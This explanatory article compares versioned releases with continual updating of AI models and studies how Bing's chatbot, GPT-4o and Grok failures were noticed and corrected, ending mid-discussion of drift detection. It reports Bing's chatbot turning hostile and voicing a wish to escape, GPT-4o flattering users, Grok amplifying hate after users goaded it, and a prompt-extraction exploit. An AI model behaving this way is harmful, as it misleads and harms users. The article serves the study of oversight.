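# Rollback and correction in AI models: versioned releases compared with continual updating

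## What does it mean to release, update and roll back an AI model?

Companies that offer large AI models to the public have mostly released them as versions. A developer trains a model, tests it, gives it a name or a date and puts it into service. The model then stays the same until the next version replaces it. If a new version behaves badly, the developer can compare it with the old one and switch back. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a new version of o4-mini, one of the models in ChatGPT, less than a week after deploying it. The company had meant to improve the length of replies, but its automated monitoring detected an increase in flagged content, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

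Researchers are also working on models that would keep learning after release from the conversations and tasks they handle. Many of them regard the lack of this ability as a large obstacle to general-purpose AI. Such a model might have no versions in the usual sense, or a new one every few seconds, so it is unclear what rolling it back would mean. That depends partly on which part of the AI system has changed.

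### The parts of a deployed system

The core of the system is a neural network, a very large set of connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start random, and training adjusts them until the network produces useful output. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment.

Developers of the leading models freeze the weights at deployment, as the AI news outlet Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job therefore doesn't change its weights. One reason for freezing them is that a network spreads everything it has learned across the same weights, so new training tends to overwrite old knowledge, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Another is that if every piece of feedback altered the model, malicious users could easily corrupt it.

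What the user meets is more than the weights. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), separate the AI model, which turns inputs into outputs, from the AI system, which also includes the interface and the configuration around one or more models. Four other parts matter here:

- The system prompt is standing text that the operator places before the user's message, with instructions on tone, length or forbidden subjects.
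- The surrounding software sets how long the model reasons before it answers, filters its output and connects it to tools such as web search.
- Retrieved content consists of documents that the software fetches when a question arrives and adds to the model's input.
- Persistent memory holds information outside the weights, such as notes about a user, and carries it from one session to later ones.

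The prompt, the documents and the notes all reach the model as text in its context window, which is the text it can process at once. A chatbot can therefore appear to know its user even though its weights have not changed.

Each part can change without the others. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time that its model GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning at some settings. In doing so it lowered one setting by mistake, and it restored that setting on 4 February. On 22 January it revised the system prompt behind the default personality of a sibling model, GPT-5.2 Instant, and on 10 February it updated GPT-5.2 Instant again to improve the style of its responses. Any of these changes would have looked much the same to a user, who would have seen answers that differed from the previous week's.

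A longer episode at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows why the distinction matters for correction. In the spring of 2026, users complained for about six weeks that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had got worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published by Anthropic, traces the complaints to three unrelated changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, which it reversed on 7 April. On 26 March it shipped code meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Engineers fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April the company added a line to the system prompt that capped final replies at 100 words unless the task needed more. It removed the line on 20 April, after a broader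 set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the model's weights did not cause the complaints. Restoring an older checkpoint would have left all three faults in place.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry manual for security teams, gives different remedies for different parts of an AI system. The table adapts these remedies and adds the ordinary software fixes from the Claude Code case.

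| Part | A change that can go wrong | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A new checkpoint replaces the old one | Send users' requests back to the earlier checkpoint |
| System prompt | Someone adds or edits a line | Restore the earlier text |
| Surrounding software | A new default, a bug, a new tool | Restore the setting or the code; disable the tool |
| Retrieved content | A false or malicious document enters the collection | Quarantine the source, remove the document, rebuild the search index |
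| Persistent memory | The system saves a false or harmful note | Delete the note or reset the memory |

Several of these remedies work only if someone saved the earlier state. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore advises operators to keep a history of system prompts and configurations as well as models.

### Three ways of updating the weights

Developers can update a deployed model in three ways. The slowest is the versioned release, a fixed checkpoint that the developer tests, deploys as an identifiable unit and leaves unchanged until the next one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company produces one. It starts with a model already trained on a large amount of text and trains it further on examples of good responses. It then has the model write responses, scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. Staff test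 many small adjustments separately and combine them into one candidate. The company then puts the candidate through standard test sets, hands-on trials by experts, safety evaluations and a trial with a small share of users. A set of tests that an update must pass before deployment is called a release gate.

OpenAI followed this pattern with GPT-4o, releasing five major updates in about a year. The gap can be much shorter. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026 and revised it on 16 March. "Months apart" therefore describes versioned releases only roughly, and they are better identified by their fixed, separately tested checkpoints.

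A product name may not show which version of a model is in use. In OpenAI's service for programmers, the name gpt-5.6 is an alias that routes requests to the model gpt-5.6-sol, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Programmers who don't want the model to change can request a dated version instead. A post on the company's developer forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, quotes OpenAI's assurance from 2023 that "each individually pinned model is stable".

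Rapid checkpointing is in the middle of the scale. The developer trains the model on live use but still deploys the result as a tested checkpoint, every few hours or days. The coding-tool company Cursor has done this as often as every five hours. Continual updating is at the far end, where using a deployed system makes lasting changes to it and nobody reviews each change as a separate release.

A system's place on this scale, from slow updates to fast ones, does not determine how easily its changes can be undone. ChatGPT's persistent memory can change from one conversation to the next, yet a user can delete a saved memory, and OpenAI offers a version history of saved memories on some plans. In August 2025, two months after it withdrew the faulty o4-mini, OpenAI released two models whose weights anyone could download. Those files need never change, but OpenAI cannot recall the copies. *Deployment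 corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a study of how developers could respond to dangerous behaviour after release, excludes open models because the restrictions it proposes would be largely unenforceable on them.

Rolling back a model requires a saved earlier state, control over the copies in use and some idea of which state to return to. A model that changed every minute could in principle meet these conditions if its operator saved enough checkpoints and knew which was good.

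### Three levels of continual learning

Researchers use the term "continual learning" for systems that adapt through use. Pacchiardi and colleagues divide it into three levels by where the adaptation is stored.

An AI system can learn from use at three levels. The first is within a session. If someone asks a chatbot for British spelling in the first message, its later replies use it, but a new chat starts without the instruction. The second is through an external store. An assistant might save a note that its user is vegetarian and, when asked for recipes a month later, suggest only ones without meat. At the third level, use changes the system's parameters, mainly the weights. For example, an office translation tool might adjust its weights whenever staff correct it. It eventually translates a technical term the way the office prefers, and nothing in its prompt or notes shows why.

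The authors express the common structure in a formula. Write z(s,t) for the internal state of the system after turn t of session s, including its earlier inputs and outputs, its memories and its weights. The output for an input x is then a random draw from a distribution

p( · | z(s,t), x).

In a completely frozen system, where nothing adapts at any level, z keeps its starting value, so the distribution depends only on x. Replies still vary because they are drawn at random, but the same question has the same odds of each reply for every user on every day. The developer can therefore learn about later use from a test at release. Once z changes, those odds can differ between two users, or for one user between March and April.

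Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count ordinary version releases as continual learning, because a release is a deliberate act by the developer and does not involve continuous, autonomous adaptation. Rapid checkpointing is a borderline case by this standard, because the model changes in response to use but people still choose to deploy each checkpoint.

The first two levels are worth taking seriously as alternatives to the third. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a study of how an agent learns unfamiliar games, similarly sorts the field by what changes during learning. An external record removes the danger that new learning overwrites the weights, but the software has to find the right entry at the right time, and errors arise when it condenses experience into notes. The same paper cites a benchmark on which keeping the full text of past work in the context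 window beat several purpose-built memory systems. Quite a lot of adaptation may therefore be possible without changing the weights, using text that people can read and delete.

### Five steps of correction

Saved checkpoints are of little use to a developer who has not noticed a problem. From here on, "correction capacity" means the ability to notice bad behaviour, trace its cause, decide to act, reverse the cause and repair the effects.

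Existing guides for response teams divide the work a little differently. O'Brien and colleagues describe four stages (preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, recovery and follow-up), and the Coalition for Secure AI describes five phases, from preparation to a review afterwards. These guides organise a team's work, whereas the five steps separate abilities that can fail one at a time. In the Claude Code case, for example, users noticed a decline early, but Anthropic at first found their reports hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints, and its own tests did not reproduce the problem. Tracing the bug then took more than a week.

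Tracing a fault is harder in AI than in ordinary software, where the same input produces the same fault and an engineer can follow it to a line of code. Microsoft notes in its incident response guidance that a prompt that produces a harmful result today may produce a different one tomorrow, and that the cause lies in probabilities shaped by training data, context and users' inputs. Deciding what to do about a fault is a separate step, and depends partly on rank. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample plan, engineers take a model offline, but the incident commander is accountable for the work and consults the lawyers first.

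Two of the main ways to correct a fault in an AI system are to roll it back and to patch it. A rollback returns the system, or one of its parts, to an earlier saved state. A patch keeps the current state and adds something to counteract the fault, such as a new line in the prompt, a filter or further training. A rollback restores a state with a track record, while a patched system is new and may have new faults.

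A restriction limits how a system is used without changing the system itself. O'Brien and colleagues list blocking particular users, capping the number of prompts, switching off features and forbidding high-stakes applications. A shutdown takes the system out of service. O'Brien and colleagues include cases where the developer also withdraws previous versions, because it is unclear whether going back to one would solve the problem. Shutting a system down becomes more disruptive over time, as other products come to depend on it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many products relied on them.

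Developers can combine these measures. OpenAI patched GPT-4o's system prompt one night in April 2025 and began a full rollback the next day. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man recommends a similar order for AI incidents, in which responders first stop the ongoing harm with reversible measures and later patch the affected components and restore a known good state.

An invented example shows the five steps together. An airline's customer assistant starts to promise refunds on non-refundable tickets. Staff at the refund desk notice when disputes double within a week. That same week, the airline had installed a new checkpoint, edited the system prompt and replaced the fare rules that the assistant retrieves, so any of these changes could be the cause. Engineers rerun fifty of the disputed conversations, restoring the old version of one part at a time and running each conversation several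 times because the replies vary. The false promises disappear only with the old checkpoint.

The sales department objects to a rollback because the new checkpoint is far better in Spanish, and a director has to overrule it. That evening the engineers send all requests to the old checkpoint. The airline must still honour or withdraw the refunds promised to four hundred customers. The assistant had also saved "refund approved" in the persistent memory for those customers' accounts, so the old checkpoint repeats the promise until someone deletes the notes.

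The engineers used the old checkpoint twice, once to find the cause and once to remove it. Which of the five steps depend on having discrete versions like that one to compare and restore, and which would still work in a system whose weights changed continually?

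## How were the Bing, GPT-4o and Grok failures noticed and corrected?

Three chatbots failed badly in public between 2023 and 2025, and their makers and the press published enough about each case to follow it through the five steps. Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile toward its users, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter people, and xAI's Grok praised Hitler on the social network X. All three companies stopped the worst behavior within days of the first public complaints, but only OpenAI is known to have done so by restoring an older model.

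### Bing, February 2023

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft launched a preview of a new version of Bing, its search engine, with a built-in chatbot (Microsoft, 2023). The chatbot ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Each time a user sent a message, Microsoft's software passed it to the model along with the recent conversation, the top search results and a system prompt.

Microsoft had been testing the model for months. According to *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's account of its safety work, the company and OpenAI began trying to provoke harmful output from GPT-4 in late summer 2022, a practice called red teaming. Other experts red-teamed the chatbot itself before the preview opened. By April 2023 Microsoft also had a partly automated test. One AI program played the user in conversations designed to provoke failures, and GPT-4 labelled the results under guidelines that staff had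 refined until its labels largely agreed with human ones. The test measured harmful content, answers that the search results did not support, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. These categories only loosely cover a chatbot that gradually becomes hostile to an ordinary user.

Users ran into that behaviour in the first days. *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) recounts that when one user mentioned, after several questions, that they were a Washington Post journalist, the chatbot replied that it felt "betrayed and angry". In a much longer conversation with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, the chatbot said that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with him.

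Microsoft published a review of the first week the night before Roose's column appeared on the morning of Thursday 16 February, as GeekWire noted. In the review, part of the company's *The new Bing & Edge* series, Microsoft traced the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions and suggested two causes. The model could lose track of which question it was answering in a very long session, and it tended to reply in the user's tone.

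Both causes lie in the text of the conversation. Each exchange became part of the input for the next, so after an hour of provocation the model was continuing a document that already read like a quarrel. Microsoft called this effect "conversational drift". A new session began without the earlier exchanges in its input.

A user in India had reported much the same thing three months earlier. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had become rude when compared with a robot. According to the post, when Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but they resembled the ones that Roose and others received in February. The software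 developer Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, saw the same arguing and manipulation in both sets of replies.

Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was the codename of an older chat feature, built on earlier models, which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. Its spokesperson added that those tests had helped inform the new Bing. Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". He may well be right, but a user, Gupta, had noticed the fault in a live test and complained on Microsoft's own website. The designer Ben Schmidt remarked that the company's representative there had no idea what was going on, and the complaint apparently never reached anyone who could trace the fault. Microsoft did not comment on the exchange with Gupta when Fortune asked.

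In February Microsoft considered several remedies, including a way to restart a conversation, controls over the chatbot's tone and a limit on conversation length. It chose the limit first, and on 17 February a second *The new Bing & Edge* post announced a cap of 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to clear the conversation and start a new topic.

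The cap made little difference to most people. Microsoft's data showed that the vast majority found their answers within 5 turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Users who wanted long conversations objected on social media, and on Tuesday 21 February Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per conversation and 60 per day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*. Microsoft's release notes show that it then added a turn counter and a choice of tones, and adjusted some behaviours that had made replies seem defensive or adversarial. It later allowed 10 turns per conversation and 120 per day, according to Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing*.

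The model could presumably still produce a hostile reply at turn 20, but the cap stopped users from getting that far. Raising the limit in small steps also let Microsoft check whether the problem came back before each further increase.

Microsoft had no obvious version to roll back to. The preview was the first public release of the new Bing. The older Sydney feature had run on different models and, if Gupta's account is genuine, had the same fault. There were earlier builds of the preview, because Microsoft was shipping small changes daily and larger ones weekly. But the hostile conversations date from the preview's first days, and Microsoft mentioned no build without them in its announcements. It could have stopped the hostile replies by switching off the whole chatbot, much as it had withdrawn Tay in 2016, and keeping the ordinary search engine running.

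### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI had an earlier version of GPT-4o to return to, and a release process that was supposed to prevent the need for a rollback. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees to describe how the April update to GPT-4o came about. Engineers narrowed many candidate versions to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, then A/B tested those on a small share of users. Users preferred the responses of one candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

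HH was also sycophantic. It flattered people and validated their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI had no release test for this. Its standard test sets covered maths, coding, chat and personality, among other things, and HH generally did well on them. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users. OpenAI had researchers working on mirroring and emotional reliance, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, but neither had yet led to a release test. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

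The A/B tests failed for another reason. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use, all of which flattery can improve. The update had also added a reward signal based on users' ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company was therefore testing the model for roughly the same quality it had just trained it to have, and a somewhat more flattering version might have scored even better.

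Accounts differ on what experts noticed in the hands-on trials that staff call "vibe checks". OpenAI wrote in its review of 2 May that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some testers worried about a change in tone and style and some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Sources told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user, and that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

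The two accounts differ on where the correction broke down. In OpenAI's version, the testers had a vague unease that was hard to weigh against numbers. If the employees are right, people inside the company had noticed and named the fault before release, and the failure was the decision to launch. In both accounts, managers weighed favourable evaluations and an A/B test in which users liked the model against the judgment of a few experts, and chose to launch. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025) considers the decision to trust the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers the biggest miss of the episode.

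The rollout ran from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April, and complaints started right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. VentureBeat reported that within days the critics included Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, and Clement Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face. The change in manner was easier to notice because it was sudden, reaching everyone within about a day.

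OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring early usage and user feedback. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it patched the system prompt. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator reportedly tricked ChatGPT into revealing its prompt and compared the wording before and after the patch. According to Fortune (2025), the earlier version included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe". If the extracted text is accurate, the prompt encouraged the same behaviour that the model had learned in training. OpenAI wrote that its edits quickly removed much of the harm, but it still took further action.

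On Monday OpenAI started a full rollback to the previous GPT-4o. This took around 24 hours, about as long as the original rollout, because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults while it moved traffic back.

OpenAI could remove the fault before understanding it because the previous version had already served hundreds of millions of people and its behaviour was known. The company decided to revert on Sunday. Its teams met on Monday to find out which ingredient of HH was to blame, and on Friday it was still calling its explanation an early assessment. Had OpenAI kept only the newest weights, it would have had to find the cause first, or train against the symptom and hope that nothing else changed.

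The previous version, which dated from late March and was called GG inside OpenAI, also had faults. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. They report that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

There had also been signs of trouble in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. So the rollback removed what the April update had added but left the milder flattery of March in place. In August, a less validating model, GPT-5, became the default, which dismayed some users who felt they had lost a friend.

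OpenAI changed its release process in several ways after the episode:

- It began adding sycophancy evaluations to the tests before deployment.
- It committed itself to blocking a launch over problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unreliable personality, even when the evidence is a tester's judgment and the A/B results look good.
- It planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models early.
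- It promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had said little about the April update because it expected the change to be a small one.

The company also said it would revise how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts for more than an immediate thumbs-up. The second commitment on the list deals most directly with the April decision, since it gives testers formal grounds to stop a release. It still depends on managers using it when other test results are good. Better release tests will also miss some problems, as happened with the faulty o4-mini that June.

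### Grok, July 2025

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. X users can talk to it in a private tab or tag its account in a public thread and get a reply anyone can read. The July 2025 failure occurred on the public account.

xAI had already had to correct Grok twice that year, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, recounts. In February users discovered an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer said that an employee had added it, and that the company took it out once users pointed to it. In May Grok started to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. It promised that staff would no longer be able to alter the prompt without review, and it began publishing its system prompts on the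 code-sharing site GitHub.

xAI intentionally made the changes shortly before the July failure. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and on 4 July he announced that the company had improved it significantly. Over the holiday weekend, xAI added lines to the prompt instructing Grok to assume that viewpoints taken from the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated. Users noticed a tilt to the right. Lucas Hansen, a programmer and cofounder of the AI non-profit CivAI, attributed it to the new prompt in an interview for *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

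At about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI made another change, this time to code upstream of the public account. The update restored old instructions that were no longer supposed to be in use, according to a company statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). On Tuesday Grok called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character, and named Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with "anti-white hate". Members of both houses of Congress wrote in the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) that it had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

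Grok's posts were public, so people noticed the failure quickly and without a special test. The posts also attracted users who made the failure worse. Far-right figures celebrated the replies, and neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*. xAI said it observed the undesired responses on the morning of 8 July and immediately started to investigate.

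The update was live for 16 hours, so it ended at about 3 PM Pacific on Tuesday. This matches NPR's report that Grok's public text replies appeared to stop that afternoon, and that it produced only images for a while before those stopped too. KEYT reported that the private tab remained available after xAI had frozen the public account.

To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the system one at a time to see whether the fault disappeared. The cause is harder to isolate when several instructions work together, because removing any one of them may stop the behaviour. xAI eventually blamed three instructions in Grok's prompt: to tell it like it is without fear of offending the politically correct, to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in the response, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

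xAI said these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its "core values" and to amplify whatever was already in the thread, including hate speech. xAI described no change to the weights during the 16 hours, but Grok was still taking in live posts because each thread on X was included as text in its context window. Grok answered hateful threads with hateful replies, which then became part of the thread for the next user who tagged it. Bing's chatbot had mirrored its users in a similar way, but each quarrel stayed within one person's session.

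xAI's remedies went in several layers. It suspended the replies, started deleting the offensive posts and said that it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts it. It removed the newly added "politically incorrect" line from the prompt on Tuesday. Later it reported that it had taken out the deprecated code and restructured the whole system. Removing the code that had arrived on Monday night was a rollback of the surrounding software, while the restructuring and the filter were patches.

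xAI may not have found the whole cause. It said the faulty code was "independent of the underlying language model", according to NDTV. However, on 12 July, the day many readers saw that statement, Musk wrote that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both a left-wing Grok and MechaHitler. He had spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative, 2025). The foundation model is the large general model on which a chatbot is built. In its first statement, on the evening of 8 July, xAI had also mentioned updating the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025).

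Outside critics also tended to blame the model itself. Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University who had worked at Twitter, said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a shift in training was a more likely explanation than a system prompt. The blogger thezvi, in *No, Grok, No*, was confident that the "politically incorrect" line would not have caused such behavior in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and suspected that xAI had been fine-tuning Grok (training it further).

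Both wrote before xAI gave its full explanation, and they objected to the line visible in the published prompt. Their objection does not refute the company's account, because xAI later blamed other lines, which had come in through the code. The case also shows a limit of publishing prompts, since outsiders may spend days examining the wrong text if instructions can enter by another route.

There is decent evidence that instructions alone can change Grok's answers substantially. thezvi noted that, by all reports at the time, the private Grok did not misbehave as the public one did, which would be expected if the fault lay in code specific to the public account. The evidence would be stronger if xAI had confirmed that both ran on identical weights. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a test in which the newspaper put 41 political questions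 to Grok under the different system prompts that xAI had used over the preceding months. Under the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the July prompt, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, the updates had pushed its answers to the right on more than half of the questions.

The same test gives Musk's remark some support. On social questions such as abortion and discrimination, Grok still leaned left under every prompt tested, which the Times took as a limit on what prompts can do. A model's weights limit the answers a prompt can bring out. So it seems likely that the update of 7 July set off the failure, and that something in the model's training made an instruction to be blunt and engaging so dangerous. Nobody outside xAI can settle how much each contributed because, as The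 Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* pointed out, the company published its prompts but gave little insight into its training data or methods.

Removing the instructions fixed the problem if they were its only cause, but if Grok 3's weights contributed, another careless instruction could cause a similar failure. This became harder to check when Musk replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 in a planned release on 9 July, the day after the failure, because good behaviour after that date is little evidence that the older model was sound.

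The episode soon affected Grok 4 too. The model had no surname, so when asked for one it searched the internet and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. Willison (2025) recorded on 15 July that xAI had fixed this by editing the prompt, which now told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. The new model had picked up its predecessor's failure through search results, not training. Restoring an older checkpoint would not have removed the meme from the web.

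On the same day, xAI restored an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers, according to The Decoder's report on the Times analysis. The company had treated MechaHitler as a fault but considered the rightward tilt desirable. A rollback reverses only what the people in charge want reversed, and xAI's owner had asked for much of what critics wanted undone.

In their letter of 21 July, the members of Congress asked xAI which tests an update to Grok must pass before release, whether the company had followed that process for the updates of 14 May and 4 July, and whether any warning signs had appeared beforehand. OpenAI had answered similar questions in its own review within a week of its rollback.

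### The three corrections compared

Only the GPT-4o failure is documented as having been corrected by rolling back model weights, so it gives the strongest support for versioned releases. OpenAI fixed the problem by restoring a saved checkpoint before anyone had established the cause. Microsoft had no version of Bing known to be good that it could restore. If xAI's own account is right, an older checkpoint of Grok would not have helped, because the bad instructions xAI blamed would have steered that one too.

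The Grok case supports keeping versions of the code and prompts around a model as well. xAI could remove a recent code change because it could tell what had changed, and reporters could show how the prompt had shifted Grok's answers because the old prompts were still available. In all three cases, users were the first to complain publicly, whatever testing the company had done beforehand.

| Episode | What changed | Who noticed | Time to first fix | What the company reversed |
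|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, February 2023 | A new product; long sessions drew hostile replies from the model | Users and journalists; a user in India had reported a similar fault in November 2022 | 10 days from launch to the caps | Nothing documented; the caps restricted use |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | The weights, through a new checkpoint | Some testers before release, then users | About 3 days from the start of the rollout to the prompt patch; the rollback ended around 29 April | The weights, back to the version of late March |
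| Grok, July 2025 | Instructions brought in by a code update, by xAI's account | Users of X and xAI's staff | 16 hours from the update to the suspension | The code and some prompt text; no documented return to older weights |

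## Why is a sudden change easier to notice than slow drift?

OpenAI rolled back the April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days but left the milder flattery of the previous version in place. This was partly because the April fault was worse, but it also arrived all at once, which makes any fault easier to notice.

### What a version boundary tells an observer

When a developer replaces one fixed checkpoint with another, the change happens on a specific date, so users who see odd answers on Friday can ask what changed on Thursday. If nothing else in the system changes, they can also compare answers from before and after the switch, knowing that each set came from a single fixed model. The change reaches many people at once, so their complaints arrive together and tend to be similar. The developer also knows what went into the new version, which keeps the list of possible causes fairly short.

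Slow drift lacks most of the signs that make a sudden change noticeable. For example, a homework assistant might become slightly more willing each week to give pupils the answer instead of a hint. A teacher who compared this week's transcripts with last week's would see no difference, and by June the teacher's idea of a normal reply would probably have shifted too. If the assistant also learns separately from each pupil, the pupils' complaints won't match.

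Timing alone is weak evidence that a new version caused a problem. If complaints about the homework assistant double in the week after a release, the cause could be the new version or the start of exam season. A staged rollout helps to separate the two. The developer gives the new version to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, pausing at each stage to check for problems. While both versions are running, the developer can compare them on the same days. In an A/B test, the software also assigns users to the two versions at random, so exams and holidays affect both groups alike, and a difference too large for chance is probably due to the new version.

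An A/B test detects only the effects it measures. With the GPT-4o update, users rated flattering responses highly, which counted in the update's favour. A trial of a few days will also miss effects that take weeks to build up, such as a user's growing reliance on a chatbot.

### How many answers does a comparison need?

Suppose graders mark each answer good or bad. The old version gives bad answers 2% of the time and the new one 8%. How many answers must the graders read before they can be reasonably sure that the versions differ?

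Statisticians first choose how often they are willing to be wrong. At 5% significance, the test reports a difference one time in twenty when the versions are in fact equally good. At 80% power, it detects a real difference of the stated size four times in five. The number of answers needed from each version is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates of bad answers, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal curve that match the chosen significance and power. For 2% against 8%, n is about 200. For 2.0% against 2.3%, it is about 37,000.

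The required sample grows mostly because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Shrinking the gap from 6 points to 0.3, a factor of 20, would by itself multiply the sample by 400. Answers vary less when both rates are low, so the actual factor is about 180.

If a grader needs two minutes per answer, detecting the large gap takes about 13 hours of reading, and detecting the small one takes about 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. A big service produces that many answers very quickly, so the small gap is still easy to find if a program can do the grading. Programs can reliably check whether code runs or whether a reply is in the right language. Flattery is harder to grade, and developers must first think to look for it.

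### How drift gets past a release gate

Suppose a release gate compares each update's rate of bad answers with that of the version it would replace. Measured rates vary by chance, so a gate that allowed no increase would reject about half of the updates that change nothing. The developer therefore allows the rate to rise by up to 0.5 percentage points per update.

Each update adds 0.3 percentage points, perhaps because each round of training slightly weakens the model's safety training. Even if the gate measures every rate exactly, all 20 updates pass, and the rate rises from 2% to 8%. If the same rise had come in one step, the gate would have stopped it, and a sample of 200 answers per version would probably have been enough to detect it.

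The developer can prevent this by keeping the original checkpoint as a fixed reference and rejecting any update that is more than 1 point worse than the original.

| After update | Rate of bad answers | Rise over the previous version (limit 0.5) | Rise over the fixed reference version (limit 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.3, passes | 0.3, passes |
| 3 | 2.9% | 0.3, passes | 0.9, passes |
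| 4 | 3.2% | 0.3, passes | 1.2, fails |
| 20 | 8.0% | 0.3, passes | 6.0, fails |

The reference version also reduces the number of answers needed to measure the drift. Telling 3.2% from 2.0% takes about 2,800 answers per version, compared with 37,000 for a single step of 0.3 points. With 2,800 answers, the measured gap still has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the alarm might come an update or two early or late, but it is very unlikely to be delayed until the rate reaches 8%.

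The developer should put the same current questions to both versions. People's questions change over time, so comparing today's answers with scores recorded a year ago would mix the effect of the updates with the effect of different questions. If pupils start asking harder questions, both versions will probably do worse, and the gap between them will show how much of the decline the updates caused.

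An old checkpoint becomes a poorer standard for comparison over time, because it may not work with newer tools and some differences from it will be intended improvements. The developer must eventually choose a new reference version. But if they do so after every update, they will compare each version only with the one before it, and small changes can again add up unnoticed.

A more general method is cumulative-sum change detection, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for inspecting factory output. It adds up small excesses over time instead of judging each day or each version separately. One common form is

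S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k).

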